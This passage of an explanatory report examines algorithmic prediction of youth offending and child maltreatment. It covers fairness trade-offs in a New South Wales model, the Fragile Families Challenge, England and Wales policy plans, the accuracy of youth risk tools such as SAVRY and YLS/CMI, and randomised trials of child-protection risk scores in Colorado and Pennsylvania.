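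If the designers instead require equal error rates, with a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 13.3% in each group, group B has 20 correct flags and about 127 false ones, and its PPV falls to 14%. Interpreting a flag then requires knowing the child's group. The designers could also keep the PPV at 50% and the false positive rate at 2.1% in both groups, but the model would then find 40% of the offenders in group B and only 6% of those in group A, which is a poor result if flagged children get help.

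Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in either group, that offenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-offenders do too. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The theorem explains only a small part of the disparity in the New South Wales results. With base rates of 26% and 4%, equal PPV and equal sensitivity would make the false positive rate for Aboriginal children about eight times as high as for other children. At birth, the actual rate is more than a thousand times as high. Most of that excess arises because the model flags Aboriginal children on little evidence but requires a nearly unreachable amount to flag other children. A designer could reduce this excess without violating the theorem.

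### Remedies and their costs

Kim and Cheng mention two remedies but test neither, and they say it is difficult to assess how well a corrected model would perform. The first is to penalise false flags more than missed cases during training, so that the algorithm flags only the children with the highest predicted risks. This would spare many Aboriginal children a wrong flag, but the model already misses 89% of future offenders when predicting at birth, and it would miss more. The list would also be no more balanced, because the few children still above the threshold would probably be Aboriginal too.

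The second remedy is to compare children only with others in their own group. A government might flag the 1.1% of Aboriginal babies with the highest scores and the same percentage of other babies. Only about 40 of the 950 flags would go to Aboriginal babies, and most of the other 910 would go to babies whose predicted risk is well under 50%. The overall PPV would fall, probably by a great deal. The government would also pass over some Aboriginal children while flagging non-Aboriginal children with a lower predicted risk, which many people would consider unfair.

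A designer could also set separate thresholds that give the groups the same false positive rate. In the two-group example, this means cutting group A's rate from 13.3% to 2.1%. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, false flags in group A fall from 100 to 16, but correct flags also fall from 100 to about 30, so the system misses about 70 future offenders it would have flagged before.

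Those seventy may be better off unflagged if a flag brings police attention. If it brings help, a remedy meant to be fair has taken that help away from the more disadvantaged group. The formulas can't determine which error rate to equalise because they don't include what happens to a flagged child.

Removing Aboriginality from the inputs would be easier, but another of the birth model's strong predictors, the number of years the mother spent in Aboriginal public housing, is an obvious proxy for it.

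Kim and Cheng call the disparities "clearly unacceptable" for many criminal justice policies, such as bail decisions, but do not rule out screening for support. They argue that any agency using such a tool should publish its methods, validation data and intended uses, because a good overall AUC can hide disparities of this size. An official who saw only their bulletin's AUC of 0.8 and the 95% figure would have no reason to suspect that almost everyone on the list was Aboriginal.

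### Whether more data would help

Supporters of prediction often respond to disappointing results by asking for more data. Kim and Cheng wanted to test whether more data would help, using a dataset so large that a government would struggle to collect much more. When they retrained the age-ten model with one dataset removed at a time, the AUC never fell by more than 0.02. Models trained on only birth, police, fines or child protection records each had an AUC above 0.7, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on all the datasets. Models trained on only education, foster care or homelessness records did little better than chance, probably because few children have anything relevant in those files by age ten.

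The datasets evidently overlap. A family in serious difficulty appears in the records of the police, the fines office and child protection, so similar records from another agency would probably add little. The tests can't show what different kinds of information would add, since the files had no data on household income or wealth and no direct measure of whether a child spent time around people who commit crimes.

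In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, researchers made predictions from much richer information about fewer children. The data came from an American study that followed more than 4,000 families with a child born around 2000, interviewing them at the birth and when the child was one, three, five, nine and fifteen. Organisers gave researchers the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including school grades, perseverance and material hardship in the household. They withheld some of the answers to test the predictions. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the 160 final models ranged from conventional statistics to many kinds of machine learning, and all of them predicted poorly.

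The best model of school grades had an R² of 0.19 on the families held back for testing. R² is the fraction by which a model reduces the average squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone, so 0 is no better than that guess and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.19 means the typical error shrank by only about 10%. The entrants had 12,942 variables for each child, which sociologists, psychologists and economists had helped choose.

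Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divided prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. If ten children have identical files and three of them will offend, the best possible prediction for each is 30%, and no algorithm can identify the three from the files. The error that remains with this prediction is irreducible. Learning error arises when a model puts the risk at, say, 20% or 45%, because its training data included too few similar children or it learned the wrong pattern. Average squared error is the sum of the two, and only learning error can shrink with a better algorithm or a larger sample.

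Adding variables can distinguish children who previously looked identical, but it also leaves fewer children of each kind to learn from, which can make learning harder. The Challenge had 2,121 children with known grades for training. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

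To find out where the irreducible error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Each family's main interviewer did not know the prediction. One girl, Bella, had a stable early childhood, but after the last data collection her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 because he spent that term playing video games in the basement while attending school online. His grades recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs.

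Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey had not captured them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl, Hennessey, had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being shut out of the house.

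Interviews like these show what a better dataset would need to contain, but not how much of the error each cause produced. People can find a plausible explanation for almost any result after the fact, and some children lose a father and still do well at school. A survey could ask about neighbours when a child is nine, though this would be expensive, but it couldn't ask about a death that will happen three years later. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) tentatively suggests that life may be too unpredictable over six years, since machine learning works best when the future resembles the past.

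The Challenge does not prove that offending is as hard to predict as grades, because the two outcomes are different and an R² can't be compared directly with an AUC. The New South Wales files do help to rank children by risk. The Australian project had about a hundred times as many children to learn from as the Challenge, but much shallower information about each. Combining that scale with the Challenge's depth might improve prediction, and nobody has yet done it, but a state would have to put every family through long, intrusive interviews.

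### The plans in England and Wales

The British government is considering something similar. In February 2026 Jake Richards, the youth justice minister, told the Sunday Times about plans to use analytics to identify children who need help to keep them from "a life of crime". In *Crime Prevention*, a written answer to Parliament, Richards (2026) said the programme would probably draw on records that government departments, councils and youth justice services already hold, including those on education, health and social care. He could not yet name the datasets. He also said the programme would not make automated decisions about individual children.

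The Ministry of Justice's youth justice White Paper, *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives*, followed in May 2026. It commits the government only to "explore how machine learning and advanced analytics could be applied responsibly" for early intervention and preventing harm. The tools should "inform, not replace, professional judgement", with safeguards against stigma, bias and unnecessary criminalisation. The White Paper also announces an innovation fund of at least £1.5 million over two years from April 2027. Preventative analytics is one of the fund's three likely priorities, so a local trial could get money fairly soon.

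The government has two main reasons. The first is that services currently act too late. In the White Paper's foreword, David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, refers to the murder of three young children in Southport by a 17-year-old known to several agencies, and writes that agencies do not consistently share information. The second is that resources are limited, and the advisory panel's terms of reference, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), argue that better targeting would let services use those resources where they do most good.

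The Southport attack is weak evidence for using machines to predict offending. Agencies already knew about the attacker, so Lammy is describing a failure to share information and act on it. Linking records so that a social worker can see what a teacher reported may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't require a risk score.

The panel is advisory, and the minister chairs it. The Ministry of Justice's *Members appointed to the Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026) lists nine unpaid outside members, mostly professors of law or criminology and people who run youth services. Someone on the panel will need to ask how a developer balanced the test data, but judging by job titles, only one of the nine, a security engineer at Barclays, works mainly in analytics. The Ministry's chief data officer also sits on the panel.

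At its first meeting, in late June 2026, the panel was cautious. According to the Ministry of Justice's summary, members objected to describing children in terms of risk, because this can contribute to criminalising them, and preferred to speak of needs and strengths. They wanted children and families to help design any new method and wanted its outputs to be clear enough for a child to understand. They also advised trying simple methods before complex ones. Some pointed out that identifying a concern about a child helps little if no service has the capacity to respond. One suggested working through concrete examples, which would be a good way to make the Ministry state what it wants to predict.

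The panel was due to meet again in the autumn. No public account of that meeting, or announcement of a pilot, seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Critics have mostly attacked the policy around the models and said little about the models themselves. The Howard League, a prison reform charity, warned in its response, *The youth justice White Paper* (2026), of a return to "a hyperactive State meddling in young people's lives". The charity mentions machine learning briefly, among several plans to intervene more, and finds it hard to know what the promised restraint will mean in practice. Its concern has a precedent in the 2000s, when the government gave police incentives to arrest children. About 3,000 children were in custody in 2007, compared with 345 in March 2026.

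The Institute for Government's *A ‘radical overhaul’ is the wrong move for the youth justice system* credits much of the recent progress to keeping children out of formal proceedings. The think tank fears that acting "at the first signs" of trouble will bring more children into them. The paper does not discuss machine learning, but an early flag from a predictive model would give authorities a new reason to act at that stage.

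The Institute's figures also show that first cautions and sentences have become rarer, which makes them harder to predict. The number of children receiving one each year passed 110,000 in 2006/07 and had fallen by 93% by 2024, to roughly 8,000. If there are about 700,000 children in each year of age, only about 1% of today's children will have a first caution or sentence before 18, compared with 5.1% in the Australian cohort. If the New South Wales birth model kept its sensitivity of 11% and its false positive rate of 0.6% in England and Wales, its PPV would drop from 48% to about 17%. The Ministry could broaden the outcome to include informal police resolutions, but the model would then be predicting even more of officers' discretionary decisions.

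In *Preventing the drivers of youth custody*, a speech to youth justice workers in March 2026, Richards said that for each of the roughly 450 children in custody, there were others "with similar backgrounds and experiences, who did not end up in custody". He took this as a reason to repair the services that help children in difficulty. Although he did not mention algorithms, his observation comes close to describing irreducible error, and it suggests that a model that uses only children's backgrounds and experiences would produce many false positives.

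The government's documents do not make clear whether a model would score every child or only those already known to services. The White Paper refers to analytics "within the youth justice system" and to combining existing assessment scores, which suggests the narrower group. The minister's list of schools, health services and social care would allow a model to cover every child. A model limited to children already in contact with youth justice services would benefit from their higher base rate of offending, but it could not identify children who had not yet come into contact with those services.

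## Risk assessment of young people already in the justice system

Courts and probation services have scored young offenders for decades. Close to 40 US states have adopted a risk tool statewide to help plan what happens to a young person after a court finding, according to *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019). These tools are used for assessment, not screening, and most are forms that a professional fills in, with no machine learning.

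### Three common tools

The Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) has 24 risk factors, which cover the young person's history, character and social surroundings, and six protective factors. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) describes how a juvenile justice professional rates each risk factor low, moderate or high, using benchmarks in the manual. For history of violence, the rating is low for no earlier violent acts, moderate for one or two, and high for three or more. The professional marks protective factors only as present or absent.

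The professional then decides whether the overall risk of violence is low, moderate or high. No formula connects the 24 ratings to this decision, so a boy with few risk factors can still be rated high if he has threatened to stab a particular classmate. Psychologists call this method structured professional judgement. The result informs treatment plans and decisions about release. Although the manual calls for a judgement, researchers often also add up the ratings, which gives a score from 0 to 48.

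The Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI) has 42 items in eight areas: offending history, family, school or work, friends, drugs and alcohol, leisure, personality and behaviour, and attitudes. A probation officer or caseworker normally completes it from the file and from interviews with the young person, their parents and others who know them (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2014, *The Utility of the YLS/CMI-SV for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*). Each problem adds a point, and the total puts the young person in a risk band, which the officer can override. Seven of the eight areas can change, so the form also serves as a list of needs for the supervision plan. An eight-item version helps officers decide who needs the full assessment.

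The Psychopathy Checklist: Youth Version measures personality traits. A trained clinician interviews the young person at length, reads their file, and scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse and impulsiveness, from 0 to 2. The checklist has no protective factors. It was not designed to forecast crime, but it is often used for that too. *Risk Assessment Tools for Children in Conflict with the Law* (Young, 2009) lists it with SAVRY under the risk of violence, and clinicians include its scores in reports to courts, where the word "psychopathy" can itself have an influence.

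### How well the tools predict

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the usual reference point. It pooled 73 samples with about 24,800 people, many of them adults, in 13 countries. The nine tools it covered included SAVRY and the adult counterparts of the other two. About 24% of the people offended during an average follow-up of four years.

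The median AUC was 0.72 for tools that predict violence. When Fazel and colleagues counted a moderate or high rating as a prediction of violence, these tools had a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 36% and a median PPV of 41%. The median PPV was 52% for tools that predict any offence and 23% for those that predict sexual offences.

The 41% is only modestly above the median base rate in the violence samples, which was 32%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, a tool used on 1,000 such people would flag about 294 of the 320 who will be violent and 435 of the 680 who won't, or nearly three-quarters of the group. A flag would raise a person's estimated risk from 32% to about 40%. A low rating is much more informative to a court, since only about one in ten of the people who get one go on to be violent. Fazel and colleagues therefore suggest using the tools to identify people at low risk.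 They found no sign that formulas did better than structured judgement or the reverse, though SAVRY may have done somewhat better than the other violence tools.

Reviews confined to young people reach similar results. A 2009 meta-analysis by the psychologists Mark Olver, Keira Stockdale and Stephen Wormith found that SAVRY, the YLS/CMI and the youth psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending about equally well. In 2019 SBU, the Swedish agency that evaluates methods in health care and social services, published *Risk and needs assessment regarding reoffending in adolescents*, a review of 43 articles on 21,698 young offenders, 82% of them boys. SBU left out psychopathy measures because it did not regard them as risk and needs tools. It had moderate confidence that the remaining tools reach an AUC of at least 0.65, which is a low threshold, but low confidence that they can identify young people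 at low risk and very low confidence that they can identify those at medium or high risk.

Results also vary a good deal from place to place. *The Predictive Validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth* (Ortega-Campos, García-García and Zaldívar-Basurto, 2017) found AUCs of 0.74 to 0.75 for SAVRY among 594 young Spanish offenders. *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)* found AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.68 among 246 male juvenile offenders in Hunan, China, and seven of the 30 items were significantly associated with violent reoffending.

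Few of these studies give a PPV, but one can be calculated for a Canadian study of the YLS/CMI summarised in SBU's *Characteristics of included studies*. Its AUC for violent reoffending within a year of discharge was 0.73. Of the 46 young people in the high or very high band, 14 reoffended violently, a PPV of 30%. Another 21 in the lower bands also did, so the top bands included only 40% of the violent reoffenders.

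Some of these "false positives" may be young people who didn't reoffend because their high rating led to help that worked. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies that followed people forward with studies that scored old files, and found no difference. They still considered the question open and called for trials.

### A model built on a therapy trial

Suh and colleagues used machine learning to train four kinds of model to predict which of 679 English teenagers would have a recorded offence within 18 months; 43% did. The teenagers had joined a trial of multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that works with the whole family at home. The main version used 20 facts that a youth service would usually have or could easily collect, including age, sex, ethnicity, household income, IQ, psychiatric diagnoses, offences in the previous year and whether a parent had offended.

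Gradient boosting, the same general method as in the New South Wales study, performed best. Averaged over 100 random splits into training and test groups, it had an AUC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 67%. Its AUC was no higher when it used all 65 variables, including measures of parenting and family life. Suh and colleagues filled in missing data separately for the training and test groups, which avoids one kind of leakage between them.

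They also tested a rule without machine learning, which predicts that everyone with a recorded offence in the year before referral will offend again and that nobody else will. Its AUC was 0.81 and its PPV 66%. Applied to all 679 teenagers, the published error rates imply about 149 mistakes for this rule and about 157 for the gradient boosting model. The model's higher AUC means it ranks teenagers better, since a yes-or-no rule can't rank two people who both have a record. A service that only wanted a list of likely offenders would have gained nothing by using the model instead of the rule.

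The rule performs well because none of the roughly 240 teenagers with no recorded offence in the year before referral had one recorded in the next 18 months. This is hard to believe of young people referred for serious antisocial behaviour, and may result from how the trial collected or coded police records. Suh and colleagues call the rule's sensitivity artificially high. But their own models rely on the same variable more than on any other, so both the rule and the models could be less accurate in a new sample.

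The model's third most important input was the trial site, which it can't use in a town that was not in the trial. Suh and colleagues have not tested the model on independent data, and the article gives no calibration results, so a youth worker can't assume its predicted risks are accurate.

The model shows why flags are more reliable in this group than in a school. A flag multiplies a young person's odds of offending by about 2.7 (0.90 divided by 0.33). The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 teenagers like those in the trial and to 1,000 ordinary pupils, assuming that 2% of the pupils will have an offence recorded within 18 months. The 2% figure is probably too high, since only about 1% of today's children in England and Wales seem likely to have a first caution or sentence before 18.

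| | Teenagers referred to the trial | Pupils in ordinary schools |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a recorded offence | 430 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 387 | 18 |
| False flags | 189 | 324 |
| PPV | 67% | 5% |

The model discriminates equally well in both columns, and only the base rate differs. In a real school the error rates would change too, because hardly any pupils have a police record. A model that relies on police records would flag far fewer pupils and miss nearly all first-time offenders.

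The base rate for violence can be low even when the base rate for crime in general is high. In *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*, 54% of 163 young offenders had a new conviction within about four and a half years, but only 16% had one for violence. At a base rate of 16%, a tool with the error rates in the table would be correct for about a third of the young people it flagged.

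### SAVRY against machine learning in Catalonia

Tolan and colleagues had data on 4,753 people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010, for offences committed at ages 12 to 17. Professionals had completed SAVRY for 855 of them, generally those with a higher risk of violence. The researchers used these 855 to compare how well SAVRY and several machine-learning methods predicted who would reoffend by the end of 2015.

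| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the SAVRY risk factors | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall SAVRY rating | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on SAVRY ratings | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.71 |

A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Facts already on file, such as sex, nationality and earlier offences, ranked these young people by risk of reoffending better than SAVRY, an assessment that takes a professional much longer. The test was somewhat unfair to SAVRY, because it is designed to predict violence and the outcome here was any reoffending. Adding SAVRY to the facts on file raised the AUC by only 0.01. This is discouraging for the proposal to improve structured tools with machine learning, which Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) review in *Scoping review on the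 integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

The more accurate models had larger differences in error rates between groups. Among those who did not reoffend, foreigners were almost twice as likely as Spanish nationals to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Women were less likely than men to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Tolan and colleagues attribute much of this to base rates, since 46% of the foreigners reoffended, compared with 32% of the Spaniards. Chouldechova's formula supports this explanation. With those base rates, a model with the same PPV and sensitivity in both groups would have a false positive rate 1.8 times as high for foreigners as for Spaniards.

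SAVRY's summed score treated the two groups much more alike, with foreigners scoring only about one point higher on average. The trade-off is that a high score is more likely to be wrong for a Spaniard than for a foreigner. Both the summed score and the professionals' overall ratings wrongly flagged young people from the Maghreb more often than Spaniards, and the gap was larger for the overall ratings.

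Models trained only on SAVRY ratings still produced a marked disparity for Maghrebi youths, even though the ratings don't include nationality. In a follow-up, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), Miron, Tolan and colleagues tried correcting for the different base rates and for the influence of inputs related to sex or nationality, but neither correction guaranteed fair outcomes.

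The size of these disparities is uncertain. Tolan and colleagues calculated their error bars by rerunning the analysis with 50 random seeds. The error bars therefore show how much the results vary with the random splits and starting values, but not how much they might vary with another year's offenders. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) analysed 4,652 records from the Catalan data and found so much uncertainty for small groups that reliable statements about fairness were nearly impossible.

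### The case for and against using the scores

Defenders of risk assessment tools point out that a judge without one will still form a view of how dangerous a young person is. For a long time, the evidence that the tools do better was weaker than most people in the field assumed. SBU found the studies of unaided judgement of young offenders too different to combine, and rated the certainty of their evidence very low. The best evidence now comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, covering 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did. The result held after the researchers accounted for study quality and differences in population and setting. Viljoen wrote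 a risk tool herself, but the team registered its analysis in advance.

Tools that predict better than unaided judgement may still not be very accurate. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues that claims of improved accuracy are too optimistic, because false positives were what discredited psychiatrists' predictions in the 1970s and 1980s. At that time, about two in three people whom psychiatrists considered dangerous did not go on to be violent. For a modern tool with a PPV of 41%, the figure is about three in five. The populations differ, so the gap between these figures does not measure progress, but a court that relied on such a tool alone would still be wrong about most of the people it treated as dangerous.

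Critics also object to applying group statistics to individuals. If 41 of 100 boys with the same score will be violent, the score can't show which 41. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools can roughly classify groups but cannot "safely determine criminal prognosis in an individual case". Defenders can answer that every forecast about a person, including a judge's hunch, draws on experience of other people, and that 41% is a reasonable estimate for a boy if nothing else is known about him. That is a good argument for using the score to allocate 40 places on a treatment programme, but a poor one for using it to decide custody, because the other 59 boys would lose their liberty to prevent violence they were not going to commit.

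The objection about disadvantage applies most directly to the YLS/CMI. Two fifteen-year-olds who commit a burglary together can get different scores. One might go to school, play football and have parents who know where he is in the evenings. The other, who has been expelled, has nothing to do all day and lives with a mother who works nights, would get a higher score. If the score leads to a school place, the tool has worked as intended, but if it leads to a longer stay in custody, the court has punished him for his circumstances. The criminologists Paula Maurutto and Kelly Hannah-Moffat have argued that such tools confuse needs with risk and may lead to harsher penalties for minorities, who are more often poor. Other researchers, whose work Viljoen and colleagues describe in the 2019 review, reply that a tool based only on criminal history could be worse, because criminal history is more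 closely correlated with race than the changeable factors are.

*Risk Based Services Reoffending and Rethinking Service Approaches* (2025), which examined juvenile justice systems in several American states, found that higher-risk young people did not consistently receive the amount, type or quality of services needed to prevent reoffending. Defenders of the YLS/CMI justify it by saying that it directs help to the young people who need it most, but a boy can bear the disadvantages of a high score and get little of that help.

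### Whether using a tool changes detention or reoffending

A tool could predict well without changing what courts do. In a 2019 review, Viljoen and colleagues found 22 studies that compared decisions made with and without a tool. The studies covered more than 1.4 million people, and 13 of them were about juveniles. Only one was randomised. Most compared the same place before and after it adopted a tool.

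In the studies that could be pooled, using a tool cut the odds of detention or another restrictive placement by 37%. If half the young people would otherwise have been detained, that would lower the share to about 39%. The odds of any reoffending fell by 15%. However, 13 of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. Detention was falling across the United States anyway, and several places had adopted a tool as part of a wider campaign that also created alternatives to detention. Without the most biased studies, neither reduction was statistically significant. Reoffending did not rise in places that detained fewer young people.

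One of the more careful studies, by Gina Vincent and colleagues, followed six sites that adopted one of two risk assessment tools, SAVRY or the YLS/CMI. Placements after a court finding fell at two sites, stayed about the same at three and rose at one. The two sites where placements fell had been placing 46% to 47% of their young people, and afterwards placed 31% to 33%. The site where placements rose went from 8% to 21%. The tools may have moved sites with unusual rates towards the middle, but extreme rates also tend to drift back towards the average on their own. Staff didn't always use the tools, and one site assessed only 42% of the young people it was supposed to. Sites with high completion rates were more likely to reduce placements.

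Only six of the 22 studies reported results by race, and all six were about short checklists for detention before trial. The most encouraging results came from Multnomah County, Oregon, where detention admissions fell by 57% for black youths and 41% for white youths after the county introduced its tool. The tool's designers had tried to keep racial bias out of it, for instance by asking whether a young person had a responsible adult at home instead of whether the parents lived together.

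Florida introduced a checklist as part of an effort to detain fewer children. After a widely reported case in which an adolescent allegedly murdered a British tourist, the courts broadened the grounds for detention and officials apparently changed the checklist to match. The researchers Donna Bishop and Patricia Griset wrote in 2001 that the checklist had become an obstacle to the reform it was meant to support.

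## Risk scores in child protection, and what workers do with them

Child protection agencies in parts of the United States use risk scores to predict harm to a child, usually from adults at home, rather than harm the child may do to others. These tools are relevant to behavioural screening as the best-tested example of scoring children from public records. Most research on prediction measures only the AUC, but researchers have run two randomised trials of these tools to find out what happens to children when workers can see a score.

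### From a phone call to a score

The best-known tool belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's Department of Human Services began using it in August 2016 and, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool.

The process starts when somebody, often a teacher, doctor or relative, reports a concern about a child. State staff sort the report into one of two legal categories. The county must investigate every allegation of abuse as state law defines it. It may investigate or dismiss the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, and the tool affects only this choice. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied about 94,000 reports,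 of which 85% were discretionary. A few of the discretionary reports concerned the child's own conduct, with 5.5% listing the child's behaviour and 4.2% listing truancy.

A call screener then identifies everyone in the household and the alleged perpetrator, and the software looks up their records in the county's data warehouse. These include earlier child protection reports, dealings with the courts, the jail and other county services, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input. Since 2018 the model has been a LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables to zero.

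For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The software converts this estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

The scores are ranks, each covering roughly a twentieth of reported children, so a score of 15 does not mean a 75% risk. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a test of a similar tool in Colorado, where a score of 1 meant a removal risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen showed the percentage in a corner, but workers seem to have discussed only the score.

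In Allegheny the software also suggests a decision at either end of the scale. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which Allegheny County DHS published in April 2024, describes the rules at that time. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

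The county justifies the tool by saying that screeners make more than 80 decisions a day and can't read every record. Before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the reports that the model would have put in the lowest-risk group and dismissed a quarter of those it would have put in the highest. That comparison relies on the model's ranking being correct, so it is better evidence that workers' decisions differed from the model's ranking than that the workers made mistakes.

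### What removal measures

Removal is a proxy for serious harm. Some abused children never come to a court's attention, and some removals may reflect poverty more than cruelty. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes a United Nations report that found more than 75% of American removals followed allegations of neglect, which often came from conditions such as unstable housing or lack of food. The model is trained to predict the courts' decisions, including mistaken ones.

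The first version of the Allegheny model also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. This was an improvement, because a hostile neighbour can report a family again but can't order a child's removal.

Grimon and Mills tested the proxy against records the Colorado model had not used. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Hospital doctors do not decide whether to remove a child, so these visits are better evidence that the score measures danger than more agency records would be.

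The base rate is also much higher than in a school. Every child the tool scores has been reported, and many come from families with a long history of reports. In Allegheny, 5.4% of discretionary reports, and 9.2% of those the county investigated, led to a child's removal within three months. Even among Colorado children with the highest possible score, about half would be expected to stay at home.

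### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, a team member could look up the score after hearing the full allegation. For the others, the screen showed no score. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

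The main results cover the 3,431 children reported during the first year, because they had enough time to appear in hospital records. Children in the control group averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injury. When workers could see the score, the average was 0.06 lower, a 29% reduction. The share of children with the most extreme hospital records was about two-thirds lower, at 0.5% compared with 1.6%. Teams investigated about 30% of families in both groups.

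Workers also did not investigate more children with high scores. They apparently chose better among children with similar scores. When workers had the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what was new in the call. The model used no information about the current allegation. Teams that had the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and the difference between past and present events in their notes. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty.

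A risk score could help workers who do not simply follow it. Suppose a teacher calls about a burn on a child whose family has six old reports of an untidy home. The old reports may raise the score, but the burn is what matters. If the score saves the team ten minutes of summarising the old reports, they can use that time to ask who was looking after the child.

The explanation is less certain than the trial's main result. Grimon and Mills chose the word categories to fit their theory after two open-ended analyses of the notes found no pattern. They can't rule out that any number on the screen, even a poor one, would have prompted workers to think harder about family history. A third group that saw a reminder but no score would have tested this.

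The 29% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 51%, calculated from the published standard error. The effect is surprisingly large for a trial in which the number of investigations did not change. If half the 3,431 children were in each group, the score prevented about 100 injury visits, while teams investigated roughly 530 children in the group with the score at the first report. Even if the score had changed all of those choices, each investigation would have had to prevent an average of nearly 0.2 visits, about as many as an average child had. This is possible, because a few children account for much of the harm and later reports gave teams more chances to act, but the true effect may well be smaller.

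Grimon and Mills chose the first-year group after registering their plan, but they report similar results for the full sample. They also found no change in hospital visits for cancer or COVID, which makes it less likely that frightened parents were simply avoiding doctors.

### The Northampton trial

The other trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, which had commissioned its tool from the New Zealand research centre that built the Colorado one. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and those with access saw the score alongside the usual case records.

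Here the score led the agency to place more of the children at highest predicted risk in foster care and to give more of them services, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron told StateScoop that the tool was a nudge to pay particular attention to a family and never an instruction to remove a child, but more removals followed its use.

| | Colorado | Northampton |
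|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No more investigations | More foster placements and services |
| Main benefit reported | Fewer hospital visits for injury | Fewer later maltreatment reports |

The two trials support different explanations of why a score helps. In Colorado, workers got better at judging information the score lacked, while in Northampton they directed more help and coercion at the children with the highest scores. An agency that buys the tool can't assume it will get the Colorado result.

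The fall in later reports in Northampton is also harder to interpret. It may mean that children were safer, but some of it could follow directly from the extra foster placements, because people have fewer occasions to report parents whose child no longer lives with them. The result doesn't show whether the additional children in foster care were better off there.

Another problem arises when a score that predicts removal also makes removal more likely. Baron described the score as a forecast of removal within two years. If a supervisor responds to a high score by placing a child in care, the prediction will count as correct. If the county later retrains the model on these records, the new version will learn partly from the effects of the old one. Hospital records are a better test of the score because the agency does not create them.

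Neither trial can show what a tool does after many years. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Teams that saw scores investigated fewer low-risk families and used a gentler type of inquiry more often. They did not treat high-risk families differently, and the effects faded over time, perhaps because workers lose interest in a score once it is routine. The study was not a randomised trial, but it covered about 130,000 observations between 2020 and 2023.

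### When workers disagree with the score

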